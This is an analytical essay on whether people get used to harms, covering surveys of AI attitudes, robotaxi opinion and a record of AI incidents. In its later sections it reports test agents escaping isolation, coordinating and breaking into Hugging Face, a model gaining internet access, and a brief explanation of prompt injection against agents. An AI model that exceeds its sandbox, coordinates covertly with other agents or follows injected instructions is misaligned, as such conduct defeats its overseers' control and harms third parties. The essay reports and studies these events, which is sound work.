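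In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues tested a way to make gradual change easier to see. They showed some people a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each year, with both reflecting equivalent warming. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record thought, on average, that climate change had affected the town more. The effect size was 0.40, which means a random person who saw the lake record had about a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person who saw the temperature graph.

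This effect is much larger than the one from repeated headlines, and it took only a different graph. Follow-up experiments suggested that the lake record worked because it gave people the impression of a sudden break between years with ice and years without it, although the warming had been steady. A critic could call that impression an illusion, even if a useful one. The participants had also never lived in the town, so they hadn't got used to its warming. The experiments show that people underrate gradual change even when they see it for the first time, and that a yes-or-no measure can help. A safety agency could try this with growing trucks by publishing, for each year's models, whether the driver can see a small child standing in front.

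But not every harm gets worse. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues studied what people do when a problem becomes rarer. They showed participants hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots less common, participants began to call some purple dots blue. They did this even when the researchers warned them in advance or paid them to stay consistent.

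The same thing happened with more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rarer, participants saw threats in faces they had previously considered neutral. When the researchers showed fewer unethical research proposals, participants rejected harmless ones they had earlier accepted.

This result fits with what Moore and colleagues found, even though the two seem opposed at first. In both studies, people judged what they saw by comparing it with what they had seen recently. This comparison makes each new case seem less remarkable when the harm keeps growing, and makes the remaining cases stand out more when the harm is shrinking.

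In the delivery robot example, better sensors cut injuries to 25 a month and complaints to 500. Levari's result suggests that residents would start complaining about near misses as well. If they made 800 complaints a month instead, the rate would rise from 20 to 32 per injury. The company could fairly say that its critics had changed their standard, and the residents could fairly reply that having fewer injuries left them free to worry about near misses. Neither argument shows which standard is right. Levari's result also may not apply here, because judging coloured dots for an hour is very different from living with robots.

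### Excusing in driving what people condemn elsewhere

In *Motonormativity* (2023), Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis tried to measure the effect of a century of living with cars. They asked 2,157 British adults whether they agreed with a set of statements. A random half saw statements about driving, and the others saw the same statements with a few words changed. In the second group, 75% agreed that people shouldn't *smoke* in highly populated areas where others have to breathe in the fumes, but only 17% of the first group agreed that people shouldn't *drive* there.

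The three researchers use *motonormativity* to mean an unconscious bias that makes people excuse harms from cars when they would condemn similar harms in other settings. A 58-point gap is very large for a change of a few words, and random assignment rules out a difference in values between the two groups as the explanation.

The gap between attitudes to smoking and driving is weaker evidence that people have stopped caring about car fumes. Driving gets people to work and brings food to shops, while smoking in a crowd does little for anyone but the smoker. Someone could find both kinds of fumes equally unpleasant and still reasonably want to ban only one. To separate bias from a judgment about usefulness, researchers would need to compare driving with something equally useful but much newer.

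The survey also measured attitudes only once, so it can't show how the difference arose. The cause might be habituation, campaigns like those of the American motor lobby in the 1920s, or lock-in, since people who can't get to work without a car are unlikely to say that nobody should drive in towns.

### From sixteen days to twenty years

The experiments on repetition randomly assigned which headlines each participant saw, so repetition is the only plausible explanation for why people judged the familiar ones more leniently on average. But Pillai and colleagues took their last measurement within a few days of the final text. They did not check whether participants' anger had returned a year later, as habituated responses often do after a long break.

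Extending the researchers' curve gives a rough idea of what repetition alone might do over decades. Someone who read about the same wrongdoing every day for twenty years would see it about 7,300 times. By the formula, their rating would fall from 81 to about 74, so they would still consider it seriously wrong. The curve is based on at most sixteen viewings and could easily be wrong at 7,300, but it doesn't support the idea that people stop minding a harm just because they keep hearing about it.

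Much larger changes happen over years, as they did in Stockholm, but experimenters can't control what else changes in that time. Newspapers take sides, prices rise, companies improve their products, and people who remember life without the product die. A two-week experiment leaves out these influences and the possibility that people will organise against the harm.

For much of the twentieth century, people in Britain breathed other people's cigarette smoke in offices, trains and pubs, and it was at least as familiar as exhaust fumes. Then researchers established that it harmed bystanders, campaigners publicised the evidence, and by 2007 smoking was illegal in enclosed workplaces and pubs throughout the country. The 75% who told Walker and his colleagues that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places were objecting to something many of them had grown up with.

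## Public attitudes to AI in surveys and elections

People in Britain turned against smoking in crowded places after living with it for generations. People have lived with AI chatbots only since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but chatbots have spread fast enough for an early test of whether the public is getting used to AI's harms. If it were, annual polls that repeat the same question should show concern falling as use rises. In the United States, concern jumped as chatbots arrived and is no lower now, although about half of adults use them.

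### Concern and use since 2021

Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The table also includes Pew's figures on ChatGPT use from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

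| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Adults who use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

From 2023 to 2026 ChatGPT use more than doubled while overall concern stayed within two points, which is about the survey's margin of error. (Pew changed the wording of its ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last increase is less exact than it looks.)

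Overall concern held steady, but it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so concern rose most in an age group that uses AI a lot.

Only 50-to-64-year-olds gave answers that look as if they are getting used to AI. The share who are more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8%, but more of them now feel equally excited and concerned. They may have habituated, or they may have found AI useful at work. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

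Steady concern does not quite rule out habituation in the other groups either. AI's harms have presumably grown with its use, so people may now react less to the same amount of harm. These percentages cannot measure that change, because someone who already answers "more concerned than excited" has no stronger answer to give when the harms get worse.

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as habituation or adaptation would predict, but rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). A series ending in 2025 could therefore have misled readers into thinking the public was getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason for the increase than unfamiliarity with AI. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number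 of jobs in the country rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and the share calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

Outside the United States, the best long series comes from the polling company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its results up to spring 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The share who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2025. People did not become less nervous even though the share who thought these products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos changed its list of countries between surveys, which makes the smaller changes unreliable, but the jump in nervousness matches the timing of Pew's.

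Some evidence from Britain points the other way. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) is the fourth wave of a government tracker survey. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's summary, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, compares it with the two previous years and describes growing trust and more optimism about how organisations use data, with continuing concern about fairness. However, much of the tracker is about data in general, and the American figures also showed less concern in 2024 than they do now. A newer government survey ran from November 2025 to March 2026, but this was its first year, so DSIT has no earlier results to compare it with.

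### Fear of self-driving cars

Robotaxis are a better test than chatbots of whether exposure changes public attitudes, because they operate in only some cities. The American Automobile Association, which taught children in the 1920s to stay out of the road, now surveys drivers about their fear of riding in self-driving cars.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
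| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The first three figures come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. Fear of self-driving cars was easing until an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. It was lower again by 2022, then rose by 13 points in a year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is barely more than chance could produce in a survey of 888 people, the sample size InsideEVs gives for 2025. Fear is lower than in 2017, but it has fluctuated so much that the trend depends on the starting year.

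Other comparisons over several years are less favourable to driverless cars. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 58% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, up from 47% in 2018. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis over those six years but more comfortable with driverless trains, which suggests they were not just reacting to automation itself. Opinion may have improved since then. In October 2026, Broderick wrote in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming up to the cars.

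People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Of the 7% who had taken a ride, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found a similar gap using a stricter question, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders saying they were extremely or very comfortable.

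People choose whether to ride in self-driving cars, so if riders are less afraid of them, the ride may not be the reason. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those over 65. The groups with more riders are also more comfortable with the cars in general.

Self-selection alone could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Out of 1,000 adults, about 70 have ridden, of whom 50 are comfortable and 20 are not. Of the 930 who haven't, about 195 are comfortable and 735 are not. If no ride has ever changed anyone's mind, then 20% of the 245 comfortable people chose to ride, compared with just under 3% of the 755 others. Comfortable people would then have been nearly eight times as likely to try the cars, which is quite believable, since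 few people would pay for a ride they expected to frighten them.

Rides probably reassure some passengers, who learn that the car stops at red lights and brakes smoothly. That would be adaptation, but it wouldn't change national opinion much yet. Only 7% of adults have ridden, so even if riding accounted for the entire 51-point gap, it would raise the share of all Americans who are comfortable by less than 4 points.

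Comparing cities partly avoids the problem of self-selection, because residents don't choose whether Waymo comes. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere (Kothari, *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*). In a campaign group's June 2026 poll of Texans, 36% of respondents in Austin, which got Waymo's service before the other two cities, said the cars were safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 4's *Poll* (2026)). But Waymo picks its cities, and it started in places with many young, well-paid people who like new technology. To find out whether the cars changed anyone's mind, pollsters would have to question the same residents before and after the launch.

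Living among driverless taxis doesn't reliably make people think they are safe. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in the spring of 2026, and only 9% rated driverless taxis safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Respondents did see an advantage in having no driver, with 21% of women rating the taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft.

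San Francisco seems friendlier to self-driving cars, though people there once disabled them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Mass Transit reports that in a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% called them a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings. The newspaper concluded that residents had come to accept and value the cars. Residents may value them, since they provide a useful service, but a single poll can't show that opinion has changed.

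Riders' acceptance also has limits. Three-quarters of Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden were as likely to want this as people who hadn't.

### Concern without influence

Public worry puts little pressure on a company if people think they can't change anything. In August 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. About six in ten said little or none, and more than half wanted more control, according to *How the U.S. public and AI experts view artificial intelligence* (McClain and colleagues, 2025).

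Adults can choose not to use chatbots, as 51% do, and companies must respect that choice. But people who never signed up for an AI service can still get a wrong answer from AI, because search engines place AI summaries above their results. Sixty percent of Americans read these summaries, and another 10% aren't sure whether they do.

Most Americans also doubt that the government will regulate AI well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in it to do so effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country it compared. Yet many still want rules, as 41% fear that federal regulation won't go far enough and only 27% that it will go too far.

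High concern about AI with low expected influence over it suggests resignation, but it matters whether the same people feel both. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 51% were more concerned than excited and about 60% felt they had little control. Based on those totals alone, anywhere from about 11% to 51% could have felt both. Turow, Hennessy and Draper avoided this problem in their 2015 survey on marketing data by asking each person both questions. Researchers need a similar survey on AI that also asks whether people had once complained or refused and then given up.

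Gallup's figures on driverless cars hint at the same attitude. The share of Americans who expect the cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in 2025, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%.

### Data centres and the midterms

People act much more readily against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals don't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, but they show that residents were organising.

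In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue after residents packed its meetings. The developer then went ahead with a redesigned version outside the city. That November, Georgia's voters elected two Democrats to replace Republicans on the commission that sets electricity rates. Each won more than 60% of the vote after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' power use.

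The difference between this and the helplessness in Pew's survey probably has a practical cause. A data centre is built in a particular place and usually needs a permit from officials whom residents can vote out, whereas a search engine can add AI summaries without a public hearing.

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence about attitudes to AI's other harms. Residents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and would object to an aluminium smelter for similar reasons. They have also had no time to get used to each new project. Still, electricity has become a large part of what Americans dislike about AI. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

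Some politicians hoped to turn this into a populist revolt against AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, Semafor (2026) reported beforehand. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

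Hardly anyone voted on AI, although half the country says it is worried, but that is weak evidence that companies have the public's permission to carry on. When both candidates promise to do something about AI, a worried voter has no reason to prefer either of them on that issue. Transformer also noted that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups in favour of safety rules did well, and it thought strong legislation had become much more likely. The local exceptions fit the evidence on data centres, because in those cases voters could decide on a particular project or rule.

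### What questions about AI in general hide

The surveys are better at showing that Americans have not warmed to AI than at showing whether they have got used to its harms. Much of what people tell pollsters about AI concerns the future, and they cannot have got used to harms that have not happened yet. In Pew's June survey, for example, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years.

Pew's main question also measures the balance between excitement and concern, so someone whose excitement faded would move towards "more concerned" even if no harm bothered them more than before. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of respondents who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% to 9%.

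In answers to survey questions about "AI" in general, growing worry about one use can cancel out growing acceptance of another. Suppose a woman stops minding the errors in AI search summaries because she sees them every day, but becomes more worried about her son's job. She would give Pew the same answer as last year, even though she has got used to one of the two harms. A national average can also hide differences between groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found that in Britain, some uses of AI particularly concern people on lower incomes and people from minoritised ethnic groups.

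More specific questions do show such differences. Americans' overall view of AI worsened, but Gallup found them less likely than in 2023 to say AI is worse than people at driving a car (down 7 points), giving financial advice (down 6) or giving medical advice (down 5). They could be right, since AI improved a great deal in those three years.

According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of employed Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. The 2026 figure is still far below the 79% who told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs. Teenagers similarly saw more harm from social media in their friends than in themselves.

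To test properly whether people get used to a harm, researchers would need to ask every year about one that people have already encountered, such as a scam call in a cloned voice or a false answer to a medical question. They would ask whether respondents had come across it in the past year, how much they minded, and whether they told anyone.

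## Signs of habituation in the record of deployed AI systems

The best evidence so far is how people, courts and companies have responded when AI systems in use did damage, because no pollster yet asks people every year about AI harms they have experienced themselves. Some trends look like habituation. Chatbots have almost stopped telling users that they are not doctors, and American judges now fine a smaller share of the people who cite invented rulings in court filings. Other harms, such as the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, drew bans and investigations within days. Most of these cases lack a count of either the harm or the objections, so only the court filings allow even a rough estimate of how often the harm draws a reaction.

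### Medical disclaimers

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the time of the first ChatGPT, included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor in about a quarter of its answers to medical questions. Newer models hardly ever include one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models from five companies on 500 questions, three times each, taken from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers. They counted a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

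| Year the models came out | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers tested all the models in early 2025 with the same questions. They report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but their figures for individual models don't support the 1.05%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 26% of skin photographs and 69% of chest X-rays, and the four 2025 models average about 10%.

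Sharma and colleagues measured what products do, so their study is evidence about companies. It did not measure harm, which here would be a patient acting on a wrong answer, or the reaction to that harm, which would be a complaint or a lawsuit. The companies may have dropped the warnings because they no longer feared trouble over leaving them out, which would be a sign of normalization.

Better models explain only part of the fall in disclaimers. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But disclaimers on the written questions fell by 96% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models of early 2025, and errors probably fell by much less.

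The disclaimers may also have protected few people. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 81% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety, where a mistake can poison someone. A disclaimer on every answer is also the kind of weak, frequent stimulus that people stop noticing soonest. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it is more useful to a patient than a remark about the chatbot's qualifications. And they used the models through the API, so they would have missed any notice displayed by an app.

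ChatGPT has such a notice, telling users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects that the notice moves the job of checking from the company to the user. If this is right, companies used the old disclaimers partly to protect themselves, and the disappearance of those disclaimers is a poor measure of how much care companies take.

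### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited court rulings ChatGPT had made up. Professionals kept making the same mistake, though Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought at the time that the story would deter them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had invented. The list had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By October 2026 it had 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). In 933 of them, someone had cited a real ruling for something it doesn't support, which is harder to spot than a ruling that doesn't exist.

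In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted the penalties in the American cases from the list. The table's monthly figures and rates follow from her totals.

| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases per month | 44 | 97 |
| Fines | 97 | 58 |
| Fines per month | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Fines per 100 cases | 18.5 | 8.7 |
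| Referrals to disciplinary bodies per 100 cases | 11.3 | 3.1 |

If a fine counts as an objection, the share of cases that drew one more than halved from 2025 to 2026. Judges tend to treat people without a lawyer more gently, but a change in their share of cases doesn't explain the drop, because it was 59% in 2025 and 61% in 2026.

But the number of fines per month hardly changed, while the number of cases per month more than doubled. This looks like a shortage of judges' time. To fine someone, a judge has to demand an explanation, read it, perhaps hold a hearing, and then write an order, whereas a warning takes a paragraph in a ruling the judge was writing anyway. Judges were already complaining in 2025 that invented citations distracted them from the merits of their cases.

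Some of the fall may also be illusory, because a case can enter the list when the judge demands an explanation, months before any fine. Of the 46 most recent American entries in a copy of Charlotin's list from early May 2026, 6 were orders to explain. Another 8 (17%) had already led to an order to pay money, in every case against a lawyer. That is close to the rate for 2025. A fortnight's entries are too few to overturn Langham's count, but they are a reason not to put much weight on it.

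The most severe penalties have grown. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700, possibly a record. The typical penalty is much smaller. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers who had to pay anything. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the penalty often depended on whether the lawyer admitted the mistake. If more lawyers now confess quickly, fines would become rarer even if judges took the offence just as seriously as before.

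A worse problem with the ratio is that the list includes only cases in which a judge noticed the invented material and wrote about it, so the count of harms is also a count of reactions. If a judge had got used to fake citations and silently ignored them, the case would not be listed. Nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed. The steep rise in listed cases therefore suggests that courts still object, although much of it must come from more people using AI to write their filings.

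Some lawyers seem to have got used to the risk of AI errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one whose law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

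Nearly all of this pressure falls on the users of AI rather than the companies that make it. American motorists won a similar arrangement in the 1920s, when blame for road deaths shifted to pedestrians. Blaming the user is better justified here, because a lawyer who signs a brief promises that it is accurate and can check a citation in minutes. It is harder to excuse the sellers of specialist legal tools, some of whom advertised their products as free of invented material. Demir cites tests in which such tools invented material in 17% to 33% of queries. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over legal actions that a woman had brought against the insurer after getting advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI told Kaste that the complaint had no merit.

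### Known weaknesses in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts on its user's behalf, for instance by reading and answering email. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger puts instructions into something the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Developers can reduce the risk, but none has a reliable fix.

In passages that Willison quotes, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that vendors treat the output of language models as dependable although they know it isn't, and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and he says they come to skip the human check because "it worked last time". He thinks this is the process Vaughan found at NASA.

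His argument is about firms. Most of the public has never heard of prompt injection, so it can't have got used to the risk.

A defender of these companies would say that they are managing risk like anybody else, since all large programs have known faults. A firm may reasonably use an agent that saves it $1 million a year if it expects to lose $100,000 a year to attacks, provided that estimate comes from testing its own agent. An estimate based on a year without attacks is close to worthless, because criminals have little reason to attack agents until enough money passes through them. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, which happen whether or not anyone profits.

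Rehberger's account is plausible, but he doesn't count the checks that companies have dropped, so he hasn't measured a trend. Willison wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines. The largest AI security incident since then had a different cause, but it shows how people reacted once an incident did make headlines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

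In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

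Neither OpenAI nor California treated the break-in as ordinary. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. California sued the company in November.

The response to the break-in is weak evidence against habituation, because people can't have got used to something that had never happened before. Responses to later incidents are a better test, but there has been only one such incident so far, in September, when a research model gained internet access. As far as is known, it did less damage than the break-in, yet the pause that followed covered more of OpenAI's work than the August pause. OpenAI therefore reacted more strongly the second time, though by then regulators and journalists were also watching it.

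None of this refutes Rehberger, whose argument is about the time before an attack succeeds. NASA also changed its booster seals after *Challenger*. The episode is also weak evidence about the wider public, since most of the visible reaction came from specialists, officials and OpenAI itself.

### The Grok images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would alter a photograph of a real person on request, for example to put a woman in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

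The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok had made. The sampling error in the overall share of 65% is less than a percentage point, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as sexualised. The figure for children is less exact, because 23,000 in 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

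The reaction was quick. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). X restricted the feature on 14 January, a little over two weeks after the surge began.

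By then the public had known about fake sexual images for years. In January 2024, people spread AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Microsoft changed its image generator in response, but no government blocked a service. Under Hartzog's cycle, the reaction should have been milder the second time, but it was much stronger.

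The harm was also far greater in 2026, so objections per image almost certainly fell. The reaction rate is a poor guide to habituation in a case like this, because a regulator needs only one investigation whether there are a thousand images or a million. It works better for harms that people complain about one at a time, such as unwanted calls.

Objections continued after X changed the feature. In June reporters at *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which owns Grok, had estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. In July Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports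 in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images, and in October it was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation.

The Grok case is the best evidence in the AI record that a familiar harm can still provoke a strong response. But it had features that other AI harms lack. Anyone could see the images, the victims included children, and Elon Musk, who controls X, already had many political opponents. When someone makes the same kind of picture with a private app, reporters have nothing to count, and the victim may never find out. The case therefore shows more about how people respond to a harm everyone can see than about how they respond to deepfakes in general.

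### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. Maitra and her co-authors cite the company's disclaimer, which reminded users that the AI was not a real person, as another example of shifting responsibility to the user. In November 2025 the company went much further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families.

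Objections to AI chatbots came much sooner than objections to social media. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death about two years after the service opened to the public, while Instagram was nearly eleven years old when Meta's research on teenagers became public. If parents had grown used to technology harming their children, they should have been slower to act the second time. But the social media cases had also made the lawyers' job easier by showing them how to sue over a product's design. Parents also notice a death, whereas they may not notice a gradual loss of sleep or confidence.

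Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. This is weak evidence that the public rejected the company, because it had other problems. Its founders had left for Google in 2024, it had lost customers through the ban on teenagers, and larger companies offered chatbots that could do the same thing.

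The service also survives. In December a buyer won it at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of its former value, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and the buyer will not get under-18s' accounts or data. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The lawsuits and the ban that followed are better evidence of a lasting reaction than the bankruptcy.

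### Robotaxi crashes since 2018

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee who should have been watching the road was looking at her phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test, and the company stopped its self-driving cars in every city. It resumed testing on a small scale that December and sold its self-driving unit two years later.

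In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not at first told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis at the end of 2024.

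Waymo's cars have since been in several fatal crashes, and the company has not lost a permit over any of them. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo from behind died.

The robotaxis were less to blame in the later cases, so these outcomes don't necessarily show a public getting used to robotaxi deaths. Uber's car failed to brake for a woman in front of it, while the Waymo in San Francisco was standing still. The Cruise crash and the one in Dallas in August 2026 are the closest match, since in both a human-driven vehicle threw somebody into a robotaxi. Unlike the Dallas car, Cruise's then dragged the person along the road, and the company was slow to admit it. Regulators punished Cruise for both, and they would probably do so again.

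People still react when a Waymo driverless car causes harm. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop. Neighbours built a shrine, and a member of the city's governing board called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. That December Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, though they had not hit any children. Federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, even though the injuries were minor.

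Waymo's record on injuries would also justify a milder response to each crash. Until its software plainly causes a death, nobody can tell whether a milder response is adaptation to that record or habituation.

### Counting coverage per incident

It would help to know how many news articles the average AI incident gets and whether that number is falling. In principle, anyone could work this out from two public collections. Editors of the AI Incident Database file news reports under numbered incidents, so the reports for each one can be counted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and groups those about the same event. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from these two collections and a third, but they kept only one article for each entry, so nobody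 can calculate coverage per incident from their dataset.

The ratio would be misleading anyway, because the collections leave out incidents that no journalist reports. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen in a year and journalists cover 200 of them, with ten articles each. Five years later, another 1,000 happen in a year, but editors have grown bored with the small ones and cover only the 50 worst, with twenty articles each.

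| Invented example | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents in the database | 200 | 50 |
| Articles | 2,000 | 1,000 |
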